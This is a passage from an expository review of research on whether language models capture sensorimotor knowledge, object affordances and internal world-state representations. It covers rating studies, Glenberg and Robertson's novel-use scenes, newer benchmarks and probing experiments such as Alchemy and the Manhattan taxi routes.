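Xu and colleagues suggest two explanations for the gap. People may seldom describe movement in text, or knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body than knowledge of colour does. More or better text could help if the first explanation is right, but would help much less if the second is. The experiment can't show which is right. Controlling for concreteness hardly changed the results, so the gap is unlikely to come from some words being more abstract than others.

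Part of the gap may come from how the test worked. Each model rated every word four times, at a setting meant to remove randomness, but with the words in a different order each time. Xu and colleagues reported in 2023 that agreement between GPT-3.5's four runs, where 1 is perfect, was 0.93 for valence but 0.22 for the hand and arm, so its hand and arm ratings must have depended heavily on something other than the word. The prompts also differed, with the Glasgow prompt asking about one quality at a time and the Lancaster prompt asking for five or six numbers per word for dozens of words at once. An error-prone format would lower the correlations even if the model had the knowledge.

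To check their results, Xu and colleagues used another set of human ratings, which included how graspable objects are. GPT-4's graspability ratings correlated with people's at 0.88, compared with 0.66 for the hand and arm. The 0.66 covers a much wider range of words, so the two aren't directly comparable, but GPT-4 may represent what hands can do with an object better than how much people experience a word through their hands.

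### Images or a better model

On some dimensions, GPT-4's ratings were much closer to people's than GPT-3.5's were. In the 2023 version, GPT-4's correlation with human ratings was 0.76 for sight, compared with 0.27 for GPT-3.5, and 0.91 for how easy a word is to imagine, compared with 0.26. Xu and colleagues suspected that training on images caused the difference.

If so, the gains should be largest on dimensions related to sight. They measured how strongly each dimension correlates with sight in people's ratings. The correlation was 0.69 for ease of imagining and 0.02 for the torso. These correlations explained about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's gains over GPT-3.5, and about 26% of the variation in Gemini's gains over PaLM.

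This fits Xu and colleagues' explanation, but GPT-4 also differed from GPT-3.5 in many ways that OpenAI did not disclose, and later results count against the explanation. Xu and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model, performed about as well as GPT-4. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 models on a different set of ratings. On sensory questions, the average correlation with people's ratings was −0.16 for the text-only Llama 3.1 8B and 0.73 for its 70B version, which has about nine times as many parameters. Qwen3 8B, also text-only, scored 0.81, while the image-trained Qwen3-VL 8B scored 0.30. Images may still help, but a model trained only on text can evidently learn to give sensory ratings much like people's.

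### Ratings and free associations in 2026

The ratings in Chlapanis and colleagues covered 751 nouns on 14 dimensions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, with an average correlation of 0.76. The paper estimates that a perfect model could reach a correlation of 0.89 in one place and 0.78 in another, so Claude was either somewhat short of the ceiling or almost at it.

Movement remained a weak point, with Gemini 3.1 Pro scoring 0.12 and Claude Opus 4.6 scoring 0.39. The much smaller Gemma 3 12B had the highest score, 0.69, so the larger models' low scores are hard to explain as a lack of knowledge. This result depends on a single question about self-motion, which the larger models may have read differently. For a noun like "river", the question could be about whether the river moves or whether the rater does. The study also included no verbs, so it provides little evidence about how models would rate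 "kick" or "delete".

Chlapanis and colleagues also tested which associations models produce without being asked about the senses. They repeated with models an experiment in which people gave four associations for each of 293 abstract nouns. For "sympathy", someone might say "hug", "friends", "joy" and "sun". The researchers sorted the answers into sensory or motor properties, inner states, social situations and purely verbal associations, and compared how often each kind came up for each noun. The best model's frequencies correlated with people's at about 0.37, against an estimated ceiling of 0.97. Models gave more verbal associations and fewer emotions than people did, and larger models did no better than small ones.

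The original participants answered in German, whereas the models used English translations, which probably lowered the correlation somewhat. But a second experiment, based on a different study with its own instructions and categories, found a similar gap. Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that models can recover how a word relates to experience when asked, but don't use this as people do when they generate words freely. They think the problem is specific to abstract nouns. But on concrete nouns the best model still reached only 0.53, while people were above 0.9, so the problem seems to differ in degree between the two kinds of noun.

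It is unclear how much this matters for action. An agent that knew a command's consequences but considered them only when asked could do a lot of damage. Free association is weak evidence that agents behave this way, because an agent has a goal and a situation to respond to, unlike someone listing what "justice" brings to mind.

### Features inside the model

Chlapanis and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look for the same information inside the 4B and 12B versions of Gemma 3. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to represent a model's internal activations as a combination of a few of its thousands of features. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to something a person can recognise.

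They took 426 nouns, had another model write ten sentences ending in each one, and removed the final noun. They recorded which features were active just before the missing word, and kept those that responded to at least five nouns of the same kind, such as social nouns. They then compared how active these features were for the 751 rated nouns with the human ratings. For most dimensions, the best feature had a correlation of between 0.6 and 0.8 with the human ratings. Picking the best of thousands of features inflates these correlations a little, but with 751 nouns, chance alone would rarely produce one above about 0.2.

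However, the features don't correspond neatly to the senses or the body. One that tracked the sensory ratings responded mainly to food, and one that tracked self-motion responded to forceful or momentous events, which isn't much like knowing what walking is like. Chlapanis and colleagues also set features to a high value while the model listed associations. The social feature raised the share of social properties by 14.7 percentage points, and the motor feature raised the share of sensory and motor properties by 4.7 points. This shows that the features influence the output, though the motor feature had a weak effect.

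### Training on the ratings themselves

Training a model on human ratings can bring its own ratings closer to people's. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on Lancaster ratings for 2,358 words on all eleven dimensions, then tested it on 1,572 other words. Before this training, the correlation between its ratings and human ratings for sight was −0.08, even though the model can take images as input. Afterwards, the correlation was above 0.8 on seven of the eleven dimensions.

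The model can't have memorised ratings for words it hadn't trained on, so it learned something general. A version trained only on sensory ratings of Dutch words also got better at rating English words for movement. In a distance comparison like the one above, its agreement with people on movement rose from 0.105 to 0.345. Training on multiple-choice questions about perception hardly improved ratings.

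Wu and colleagues think that training reorganised the model's representations to be more embodied, because the words it rated most accurately before training were mostly not the ones it rated most accurately afterwards. But they compared only the model's answers, and a model that had learned to use a 0-to-5 scale as people do could show the same pattern. The failure of the multiple-choice training fits this second explanation well.

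Training on 25,938 more text examples closed much of the gap, so a high score can't show that a model has sensory experience. A model may also have the knowledge but report it badly, so a low score doesn't show that the knowledge is missing.

### What blind people learn from language

People who have never seen can also know a good deal about sight. Xu and colleagues cite several studies, including one by Marina Bedny and her colleagues, in which people born blind understood and responded to colour concepts much as sighted people did. This suggests that people can know how words relate to a sense without having experienced it.

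Harnad replied that blind people have other experience to draw on, while a text-trained model has none. Xu and colleagues also note that touch and sensations inside the body carry information related to vision, so someone who has handled a ball already knows about its shape. The evidence that language can make up for one missing sense therefore doesn't show that it can make up for all of them at once.

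### Feelings and consequences

Deleting a row feels nearly the same to the hands as inserting one, and transferring a file feels similar to modifying it. A model could therefore match human ratings perfectly on all eleven Lancaster dimensions and still be unable to identify which action removes the data.

For verbs such as "kick", "lift" and "push", how an action feels is more closely tied to whether it will work. A driver with a bad back who is alone with a stalled car probably can't push it to the garage. A model could infer this from text about cars and backs, without rating how much "push" involves the torso. But if it doesn't link pushing a car to back strain, it may predict that the car will move.

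## Judging new uses of ordinary objects

Whether an action works depends on both the object and the person. The psychologist James Gibson used the word "affordance" for an action that an object makes possible for someone with a particular body. A chair affords sitting to an adult but not to an elephant. An adult can also hold up a chair to fend off a dog, but a small child can't.

Familiar uses are a poor test of whether a text-trained model represents the physical properties that make an object suitable for a task. So many sentences describe people sitting on chairs and drying themselves with towels that a model can match the noun to the verb without any information about legs or absorbent cloth. Jones, Chang and colleagues (2022) give a harder example in *Distributional Semantics Still Can't Account for Affordances*, chiselling ice off a windscreen with a golf club or a ham sandwich. As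 with the wet mattress, hardly anyone has written about this, so a model has to use text about hardness, length and grip to infer which would work better.

### A sweater full of leaves

In *Symbol Grounding and Meaning* (2000), the psychologists Glenberg and Robertson tested latent semantic analysis (LSA) on new uses of ordinary objects. LSA learns distributional representations from a table of counts like the one for "delete" and "bake", except that each column stands for a whole text, in this study one of about 38,000. LSA then compresses each word's row into a vector of a few hundred numbers. This compression gives similar vectors to words that occur in similar texts, even if they never occur in the same one. A sentence's vector is the average of its words' vectors.

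Glenberg and Robertson wrote 18 short scenes, each with a usual, a workable and an unworkable ending. One scene begins, "Marissa forgot to bring her pillow on her camping trip." The workable ending is "As a substitute for her pillow, she filled up an old sweater with leaves." The other two endings change only the last word. Here are LSA's scores for all three:

| Ending | Filling | Cosine between ending and opening | Cosine between filling and "pillow" |
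| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Usual | clothes | 0.63 | 0.24 |
| Workable | leaves | 0.58 | 0.08 |
| Unworkable | water | 0.55 | 0.06 |

Twenty-four students rated how sensible each ending was, from 1 (nonsense) to 7. Those who did this task first gave average ratings of 6.10 to usual endings, 4.32 to workable ones and 1.31 to unworkable ones. The average LSA cosine between the ending and the opening was 0.42 for workable endings and 0.43 for unworkable ones. Between the two key words, it was 0.06 for both kinds of ending.

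LSA failed to separate workable and unworkable endings partly because Glenberg and Robertson wrote the endings so that their LSA scores would match. They could probably have found other scenes in which LSA scored the workable ending higher. But their result does show that people use information that LSA's scores don't contain. The scores also didn't predict which endings people preferred among those of the same kind. The endings weren't written to produce that result, but 18 scenes are too few to rule out a modest correlation.

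A second experiment used each object in both a workable and an unworkable way, because "water" and the other unworkable objects might have just sounded odd. In one item, Kate is cleaning her kitchen after a party. In the workable versions, she either raises a broom to get gum off a ceiling tile or kneels to scrape beer stains off a floor tile. In the unworkable versions, she raises the broom to clean a floor tile or kneels to scrape a ceiling tile. Students who rated sensibility first gave the workable versions 5.34 and the unworkable ones 2.25, while LSA's averages were 0.31 and 0.30. A modern model might pass this item just by matching "ceiling" to "ceiling tile", so it's a weaker test now than it was in 2000.

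Glenberg and Robertson also tested verbs with new meanings. One story described a table with a short leg and a pile of hardcover books nearby, followed by the sentence "She booked the leg." When the verb already had another meaning, as "book" does, 96% of students' paraphrases gave the intended action, such as putting a book under the leg. Only 13% did when the same sentence followed a story in which that action made no sense. The students had used the objects and the goal to work out what action a verb described, without having learned that use of it.

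Glenberg and Robertson proposed that people link words to objects or to perceptual memories of them, work out what a body can do with those objects, and check whether the actions fit together. Their experiments don't establish this explanation, since they show only that people have knowledge that LSA lacks. In a later experiment cited by Jones and colleagues, Johns and Jones added people's ratings of what things are like to perceive to text-based vectors. The enriched vectors ranked the three kinds of ending in the same order as people did. So the missing information may well have been perceptual, but the program could use it as numbers, without a body.

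### GPT-3 and the same 18 scenes

Jones and colleagues gave the original scenes to BERT and RoBERTa, which fill in missing words and have about 340 million parameters each, and to GPT-3, which predicts the next word and has 175 billion. Their main measure was surprisal, which for a word with probability p is

surprisal = −log₂ p

A word with a probability of 1 in 8 has a surprisal of 3 bits, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. In one scene, Erik has been wading in a lake and dries his feet with his towel, his shirt or his glasses. If a model represents the fact that glasses don't absorb water, "glasses" should have a higher surprisal than "shirt".

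GPT-3 reliably distinguished workable from unworkable objects (p = 0.003), but BERT and RoBERTa did not. GPT-3's result undermines the claim that learning from text can't capture affordances at all. It may have succeeded where the other two failed because it had far more parameters and training text.

GPT-3 still fell well short of people. Jones and colleagues collected new ratings from 123 students, each of whom saw only one ending per scene. GPT-3's surprisal explained 13% of the variation in ratings of workable and unworkable endings, while the distinction between workable and unworkable alone explained 34%.

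Surprisal is an imperfect measure of this knowledge, though. If Erik dried his feet on an old curtain, the word "curtain" would be improbable even though the curtain would dry them. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, a 2025 paper, concludes that language models' predictions don't reliably separate impossible events from improbable ones. GPT-3 may therefore have had more information about how objects can be used than its word probabilities reflected.

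Jones and colleagues thought the gap might exist because models lack innate concepts, deliberate reasoning or somewhere to keep intermediate results, rather than because they lack a body. Many current models write out their reasoning before answering, which gives them something like the last two.

### From actions to properties

To judge whether an object suits a new use, you need to know which properties the use requires. Drying your feet, for example, requires something absorbent. In *Do Neural Language Representations Learn Physical Commonsense?*, Forbes, Holtzman and Choi (2019) tested whether language models' representations capture this link between actions and properties, such as that something you can plug in probably uses electricity. They tested it separately from the more familiar link between objects and what people do with them. They asked people to label objects in photographs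 with properties and common actions, then trained classifiers on representations from several language models to judge which pairs went together.

They scored the models with F1, which combines precision P, the share of the pairs a model accepted that were right, and recall R, the share of the right pairs that it accepted:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

BERT did best, scoring 0.88 at matching objects to actions but only 0.37 at matching actions to properties. Forbes and colleagues concluded that such models learn only associations that people have explicitly written down.

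The two scores are weaker evidence for that than they appear. A rule that ignored the object and gave the most common answer for each action scored 0.82 on the first task, so BERT's 0.88 needn't reflect much knowledge of objects. On the second task, a human expert scored 0.40, barely above BERT. The expert has a clear lead only when one averages separate scores for each action or property. By property, for instance, the expert averaged 0.67 and BERT 0.25. But the expert judged only 50 samples per task, which is very few for such averages.

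### Learning affordances from movement

If text leaves out physical properties, a model might learn them by watching objects move. In *Pretraining on Interactions for Learning Grounded Affordance Representations*, Merullo, Ebert and colleagues (2022) simulated pushes and throws of 39 objects and trained networks to predict where each object would go next. They then used probes to read from the networks' activations whether an object could roll, slide, stack, bounce, contain things or fit in a grasping hand.

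Networks that received three-dimensional positions did 4 to 11 percentage points better than one that received ordinary video. They did better even on stacking and containing, although no object in the simulation was ever stacked or filled. Presumably the shapes that make a thing stackable also affect how it tumbles. But an untrained network with three-dimensional input also beat the video network on every affordance, so much of the advantage came from the form of the data. A corner of a rolling object goes up and down, while a corner of a sliding object stays level, and a probe can detect that difference with little help from the network.

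In *Do Trajectories Encode Verb Meaning?*, Ebert, Sun and Pavlick (2022) asked people which of 24 verbs described short clips of a simulated object. The object's raw positions and rotations were enough to identify some verbs, such as "fall". Training a network to predict the object's movement helped with finer distinctions, such as between "roll" and "slide".

Neither study included a text-trained model, so neither shows that networks learn affordances better from movement than from text. The networks also learned only by observation. Unlike an agent running a command, they never chose a push and then observed its result.

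### Models from 2025 and 2026

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of Glenberg and Robertson's experiment with a model from 2025 or 2026. Two newer benchmarks test related abilities, and both were difficult for the models.

*AFFORDANCE20Q* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a guessing game in which a model has to find out what a hidden object can be used for. The model sees eight possible uses and may ask up to 20 yes-or-no questions about the object's material, shape, size and surface. Random guessing would win 12.5% of games. People won 64.2%, Gemini 2.5 Pro won 45.9% and GPT-5 won 35.5%. Models did best on uses that depend on one property, winning 55.2% of games about conducting heat. They won only 3.8% of games about sinking in water, which depends on the object's material, whether it is hollow and whether it soaks up water.

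When Jiang and colleagues named the object and asked for its use directly, models chose correctly 54.6% to 75.6% of the time. The researchers take this as evidence that models can answer by recalling what the object is for. But someone who hears "knife" also learns that the object is sharp and rigid, and could reason from that. The game also requires good questions, and after about the fifth one, the models' questions hardly narrowed the options. A model could therefore score low because it asks poor questions, even if it knows which properties matter.

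A smaller check by Jiang and colleagues gives better evidence about reasoning. They changed the object's properties in 30 games so that a different use became correct, for example by making a blade soft and flexible. GPT-5 won 13 of the original games and 9 of the altered ones, while Gemini 2.5 Pro won 13 of the original games and 15 of the altered ones. In the altered games, GPT-5 chose the originally correct answer only twice, and Gemini never did. The changes in score mean little with so few games, but models that relied on what such objects are usually like should have chosen the original answer much more often.

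*CreativityBench* (Qian, Ha and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the original question. Each of its 14,000 tasks describes a problem and a set of household objects, with the properties of every part, and the model must choose the object and part that would solve the problem. For example, the sharp tip of a key can open a sealed box. On average, ten models chose the intended object 51% of the time, but chose both the intended object and the intended part only 19% of the time. They did better when the intended use was more common, as one would expect if they relied partly on uses they had read about.

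GPT-5.2 generated both the tasks and their answers, but when it tried to solve the tasks, its solutions matched those answers only 18% of the time. This may be because finding a use for an object is harder than inventing a problem around a known use, or because many of the problems have other good solutions. Qian and colleagues used a language model to screen for better alternatives, but that doesn't establish which explanation is right.

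They also tested whether more deliberate reasoning would help. On 100 problems from an older collection, they told GPT-4.1-mini to list each object's parts, infer their properties and then derive possible uses. Its average feasibility score, judged by GPT-5.2, rose only from 3.44 to 3.52 out of 5. This is weak evidence against the idea that models lack only a reasoning procedure, though a model trained to reason at length might gain more.

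### What a clean test needs

A current model might pass the original test because its training data included the answers. Glenberg and Robertson put their scenes on a public website, and both their article and the 2022 repetition explain why Erik can't dry his feet with glasses. Those explanations would help a model, but memorising the scenes alone wouldn't help much, because the workable and unworkable endings appear side by side.

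The uses may also be less new to GPT-3 than they were to LSA, which had learned from only about 38,000 texts, while GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens. In another of the original scenes, Mike protects his face from a freezing wind with a newspaper. LSA found almost no connection between the key words in such scenes. But cyclists have long stuffed newspaper down their jerseys to keep out the wind, and some have surely written about it. A model that learned the trick from such accounts would have learned a real effect from text, but its success wouldn't show that it could work out an effect nobody had described.

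A clean test would therefore need new scenes that stay private until the models have answered, and people should answer the same ones. It should also change a physical detail so that the answer reverses. Glenberg and Robertson point out, for example, that Erik could dry his feet with his glasses if they were huge and carved out of sponge. *Testing Causal Models of Word Meaning in GPT-3 and -4* (2023) uses a similar method with unnamed objects. In one scenario, someone presses a bundle of thick cloth on a four-foot stick against a spill, and another version replaces the cloth with plastic bags. An affordance also depends on the user, so a test could ask whether a toddler could use the chair to fend off the dog.

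A model could rate a sentence about a sweater full of water as nonsense just because nobody writes about one, without representing the fact that water runs out through wool. Asking what the sweater and the ground would be like a minute later would be more informative, because it tests whether the model can predict what would happen.

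## Reading the state of the world inside a model

Researchers can examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer, to check whether they contain the state of the world that the text describes. Asking the model a question, such as what the ground under a sweater full of water will be like a minute later, shows only what it answers.

Such a study might show that researchers can read a fact from the model's activations, for example that the second beaker on a table is empty. It might show that the model uses this fact, so changing it inside the model changes what the model writes. Or it might show that the model has a general rule for updating the fact that works for any beaker and through a series of actions. These findings are separate because a model can contain a readable fact that it never uses, or use a fact without having a general rule for updating it.

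### Seven beakers

*Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021) uses a task called Alchemy. Each text lists the contents of seven beakers ("the first beaker has 2 green", and so on), then gives instructions, written by people, for draining, pouring and mixing the liquids. The text doesn't list the contents again, so if the first beaker starts with 2 units of green and someone drains 1 unit, a reader has to work out that 1 is left.

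The models were BART and T5, both small and trained on text. Each has an encoder, which turns a text into one vector per token, and a decoder, which writes new text from those vectors. The encoder uses the words on both sides of a token, so its vector for "green" in the opening list can reflect an instruction that comes much later. Li and colleagues trained both models a little further on Alchemy texts to predict the next instruction, and then froze them.

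They then trained a probe to read the final contents of each beaker. It works like this:

1. The encoder processes the whole text, including the instructions.
2. The probe averages the vectors for the eight tokens that describe one beaker in the opening list. Call the average v.
3. For each possible content c, the encoder also processes a short sentence such as "the first beaker has 1 green", and the average of its vectors is e(c).
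4. The probe picks the content with the highest score, where

score(c) = e(c) · (Pv + q)

Training adjusts only the matrix P and the vector q. The probe is this simple for a reason, since a more powerful one might work out the contents itself from a record of the text. Here is how often it was right on texts it hadn't trained on, along with several controls:

| | A given beaker | All beakers in a text |
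| --- | --- | --- |
| T5 | 75.5% | 14.3% |
| BART | 75.0% | 7.6% |
| Network trained only on Alchemy | 62.8% | 1.5% |
| Untrained network | 64.9% | 0.4% |
| Assuming that nothing changed | 62.7% | 0.0% |
| Guessing the most common final content | 32.4% | 0.0% |

The 75% is less impressive than it looks because most beakers end up as they began. According to *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026), Kim and Schuster later traced most of the reported accuracy to trivial cases. The beakers whose contents changed are a better test, because assuming no change is always wrong for them. Li and colleagues report that the probe on BART was correct for 55% of those beakers and 87% of the unchanged ones. The probe also made more errors as instructions accumulated, getting 11% of beakers wrong after one instruction and 33% after four.

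So the activations did contain some information about effects, and most of it came from ordinary text. The probe identified the contents of 74.1% of beakers from the activations of a T5 that had not been trained on Alchemy, but with a network trained only on Alchemy it did no better than assuming that nothing had changed. The information about each beaker was mostly in the activations for the words describing it. When Li and colleagues tried to read one beaker's contents from the words describing another, the probe barely beat guessing the most common content.

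A simple probe can also miss information. When Li and colleagues trained a whole BART decoder to write out the final state, it got every beaker right in 53.5% of texts, compared with 7.6% for the linear probe. The encoder may have represented much more of the state than the linear probe could read, or the decoder may have computed some of it from the instructions.

### What the probe learns by itself

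Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, designed a control for this problem. They generated 500,000 random programs that move a robot around an 8-by-8 grid using five commands: move forward, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick one up. They then trained a new 350-million-parameter model to predict the next token in texts containing these programs. Each text gave five starting grids with their final grids, then the program that turned each starting grid into its final grid. The texts never showed the grids in between.

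By the end of training, the model wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new pairs of starting and final grids. Jin and Rinard hadn't given it a way to interpret the examples, which Bender and Koller had thought a model learning Java would need.

Jin and Rinard trained probes to read three facts from the model's activations after each command: which way the robot faces, how far it is from where it started, and whether an obstacle is in front of it. But a probe might succeed even if the activations held only a list of the commands so far, because the probe could learn during its own training what each command does.

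To test this, they changed what the commands mean and trained new probes on the same activations. Suppose the robot faces north and the program is "turn right, move". Normally the robot ends up one square east, facing east. Under one set of altered meanings, "turn right" moves the robot forward and "move" turns it left, so it ends up one square north, facing west. If the activations held only a list of commands, a probe should learn the altered meanings as easily as the real ones.

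The new probes did worse:

| Probe | Real meanings | Left and right swapped | All five meanings changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| 1-layer network | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| 2-layer network | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

(Each figure is the geometric mean of the probe's accuracy on the three facts.)

The model therefore represented something about what the commands do. But the most powerful probe lost only about 6 points when all the commands' meanings changed, so its 82.3% score greatly overstates the evidence that the model tracked the robot. The 6-point drop doesn't measure how much the model represented either, because a probe can sometimes calculate the altered state from the real one. For instance, if left and right are swapped and there are no obstacles, the robot's new path is a mirror image of the old one.

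Jin and Rinard also report that during the second half of training, the probes' accuracy rose along with the share of the model's programs that were correct. We would expect this if the model needed to track the robot to write good programs, but two abilities can improve together without one depending on the other.

### Swapping one beaker

In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) compare a successful probe to someone who studies the ripples on a pond to work out which letters were thrown into it. The ripples carry information about the letters, but the pond doesn't use it. A probe may likewise find information that the model doesn't use, so to test whether the model uses a fact, researchers have to change its internal representation of that fact and check whether its output changes.

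Li and colleagues used two texts that began with the same list of beakers. One ended with an instruction to drain everything from the first beaker, and the other with an instruction to drain everything from the second. They ran both texts through the encoder. In the vectors for the first text, they then replaced those that described the second beaker with the corresponding vectors from the second text. The combined vectors should represent both beakers as empty, a state that neither text described.

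The decoder then wrote the next instruction from the combined vectors. If it treats both beakers as empty, the instruction shouldn't involve pouring, draining or mixing the contents of either. T5's instructions met this condition 75.4% of the time, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% when the decoder received the unaltered vectors for each text. BART's rate rose to 57.7%, from 20.4% and 16.1%.

This is good evidence that the models used the information. Millière and Buckner describe three conditions philosophers commonly set for saying that an activation represents a fact: it must carry information about the fact, influence behaviour in a way that suits the task, and be able to be wrong. A probe can show only that the information is there. The swap is also relevant to the other two conditions, because the models mostly avoided using a beaker that was full according to the text.

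But Li and colleagues used computer-generated instructions for this experiment, and emptiness is about the simplest fact one could change. They also point out that the experiment doesn't show whether a model makes its ordinary mistakes because it represents the state wrongly. For example, a model might correctly represent a beaker as empty and still tell someone to pour from it.

*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports similar evidence for newer models, though not about actions. The researchers gave six open models, with up to 9 billion parameters, 20,000 letters each from a random process that moved between a few hidden states. The best possible predictor of the next letter would track how probable each hidden state was, given the letters so far. Linear probes on the models' activations explained 83% to 99% of the variation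 in those probabilities at the best layer. When the researchers replaced the part of the activations that the probes read with values for an unrelated set of probabilities, the models' predictions became much worse. When they inserted the right values instead, the predictions stayed about as good as before.

The models hadn't trained on these processes, most of which Balcells and colleagues had invented for the study. So the models must have worked out from the letters alone what to track. This typically took 5,000 to 10,000 letters, far more practice than an agent gets with an unfamiliar database.

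### Good directions from an impossible map

A model can also use information about its position without representing the world consistently. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models only on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan, with no ordinary language or map. Each text gave a start, a destination and a list of turns, such as "north, east, east". Almost every turn the models predicted was legal, and a probe could usually decode the current intersection from their activations.

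Vafa and colleagues argue that predicting legal moves is a weak test. They describe a version of Connect Four with seven columns that each hold 1,000 disks. Someone who picks columns at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full. It takes a long series of moves to reveal that the player is ignoring the board.

They therefore tested whole series of turns. Suppose two taxis bound for the same destination reach the same corner by different routes. From then on, the same turns are open to both. If s₁ and s₂ are the turns taken so far, q(s) is the state they lead to (the corner and the destination), and L(s) is the set of continuations that the model accepts, then a consistent model satisfies

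if q(s₁) = q(s₂), then L(s₁) = L(s₂)

Vafa and colleagues counted a continuation as accepted if the model gave every turn in it a probability above 1%. They also tested the reverse, which is whether a model accepts different continuations in different states when it should. Here are the results, with 1 as a perfect score in the third and fourth columns:

| Journeys in training | Probe finds the corner | Same state, same continuations | Tells different states apart | Valid routes with 1% detours | Valid routes with 10% detours |
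| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shortest routes | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 69% | 8% |
| Shortest routes, with noise | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 52% | 3% |
| Random routes | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% |

The model trained on shortest routes completed 99% of journeys without detours. But at a 1% detour rate, where each turn had a 1% chance of being replaced with another legal one, almost a third of its routes were invalid. Vafa and colleagues also drew the map that best fitted the routes written by the model trained on random routes. It had streets running in impossible directions and passing over other streets. A few random errors don't explain this, because when they added errors to correct routes at the same rate as the model's, the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

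The consistency test is strict, though. A pair of routes counts as a failure if the model accepts even one continuation after the first route but not after the second. The model trained on random routes failed for half the states, and its map was impossible in places, but it still completed 97% of journeys when each turn had a 50% chance of being replaced.

General-purpose language models also had trouble with this test. In a puzzle about seating three people, GPT-4 solved every case in which the clues determined where everyone sat, but it scored only 0.21 at treating sets of clues as equivalent when they allowed the same seating arrangements.

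The advantage of random routes may matter for learning from ordinary text. A model trained only on sensible journeys has little chance to learn what happens after a wrong turn. People's accounts of what they did probably have the same bias, since few people write down pointless actions and their results.

### Planners that track some facts

In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) tested how training data affects a pretrained language model. They fine-tuned Gemma-2-9B on plans for moving blocks with a robot arm and for delivering packages by plane. Each plan gave a goal and a starting state, followed by a series of actions. In the main version, the plans didn't include the states between actions. The fine-tuned models solved about 99% of new problems of the same size.

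Emami and colleagues then tried to read facts about the state partway through a plan. Their linear probes distinguished valid actions from invalid ones almost perfectly, and could also read whether the robot arm was empty. But the probes did poorly at reading which block was on top of which, and in the delivery problems they did worst at reading where each package was.

Emami and colleagues suggest that the poor results may partly reflect the data used to train the probes, since the arm is empty about half the time, whereas any particular block is rarely on top of another. The arm is also easy to read because its state follows directly from the latest action. After a valid "pick-up" or "unstack", the arm is holding a block, and after "put-down" or "stack", it is empty. The probe received the activations for the latest action, so it could get this right from the verb alone. Which block is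 on which is a better test of whether a model represents the state of the world, because the model has to keep track of earlier actions to know it.

Emami and colleagues checked whether a planner gave every valid next action a higher probability than every invalid one. On the block problems, planners trained on random series of valid actions did so for 80% of plans, compared with 9% for planners trained on the shortest plans. Yet the probes could distinguish valid from invalid actions in both kinds of planner.

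The planners trained on the shortest plans had learned to write the best next action, so they should give a low probability to a legal move that leads nowhere. Their low score may therefore reflect this training more than a failure to use knowledge they had.

The results on larger problems are more worrying. The planners trained on random actions in problems with three to five blocks reached the goal in none of the six-block test problems, although probes could still read which actions were valid. A planner also has to choose among the valid actions, so this failure could have several causes. Emami and colleagues didn't change the activations to see whether the plans changed, so it is unknown whether the planners used any of the facts that the probes read.

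### One map for "fill red"

A model with a general rule for what "fill red" does might contain a single operation that turns its activations for any container into those for the same container filled with red. Yang (2026), in *A Calibrated Test of Internal Action Maps*, looked for such operations in Qwen3-4B, an open 4-billion-parameter model with further training after text prediction. The test used a simplified version of Alchemy in which each container is either empty or full of red, blue, green or yellow, and each of the five actions empties a container or fills it with one colour.

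Let h be the activation at the last token of a text that describes a container, and let h′ be the activation at the last token once the text also includes an action. Yang looked for a map of the form

A(h) = Wh + b

for each action, where W is a matrix and b is a vector. The map for "fill red" has one W and one b, which have to work whatever the container held before. Yang fitted the maps on some containers and tested them on others, using

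error = ‖A(h) − h′‖ / ‖h′ − h‖

The top of the fraction is the distance between the prediction and the activation the model produced. The bottom is how far the action moved the activation. Suppose h is at (0, 0), h′ is at (10, 0) and the map predicts (8, 4). The prediction misses by about 4.5 and the activation moved by 10, so the error is about 0.45. A perfect map has an error of 0, and a map that assumes no change has an error of 1.

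At layer 28 of the model's 36, the average error for new containers was 0.519. The maps therefore partly generalized to new containers, but their predictions were still off by about half the distance the activations had moved. Adding the same vector to every h did much worse, with an error of 0.917. The maps' average error was slightly above the threshold of 0.50 that Yang had set in advance, but refitting them with data from one more container lowered it to 0.474, so the miss matters little.

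The maps failed more clearly when Yang combined them. Suppose a green container is filled with red and then with blue. If the maps were general rules, applying the map for "fill red" and then the map for "fill blue" to the first activation would give a result close to the activation for the whole series. Combining maps this way gave an average error of 0.811. A single map fitted directly to each two-action series had an error of only 0.443, so maps of this form could do better. Applying only the map for the last action gave an error of 0.685, so including the first step made the prediction worse, even though filling a container with blue makes the earlier red irrelevant.

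Despite this failure, the model's activations did contain information about the containers. At the same layer, a probe read the right state 83% of the time, compared with 21% for a control probe trained on random labels. Changing the part of the activation that held the state also changed the model's output. At layers 4 and 16, the maps fitted single actions better, with errors of 0.299 and 0.347. But the maps still failed to combine, and changing the activations there had no detectable effect on the output. Yang found no layer where the maps combined and the model also used the state.

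To check that a system could pass this test, Yang built an artificial set of activations for the 120 orderings of five objects, in which each swap of two objects was exactly a map of the required form. The test recovered those maps almost perfectly, both individually and when applied in sequence.

This is a single-author preprint about one model and one family of maps, and it covers four layers and only the last token of the text. Yang doesn't rule out a general rule that is nonlinear or spread across several tokens or layers. According to *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026), text-trained models can follow a series of changes to a limited degree, and training on code makes them considerably better at it. They must therefore have some way of tracking changes, even if it doesn't use maps like these.

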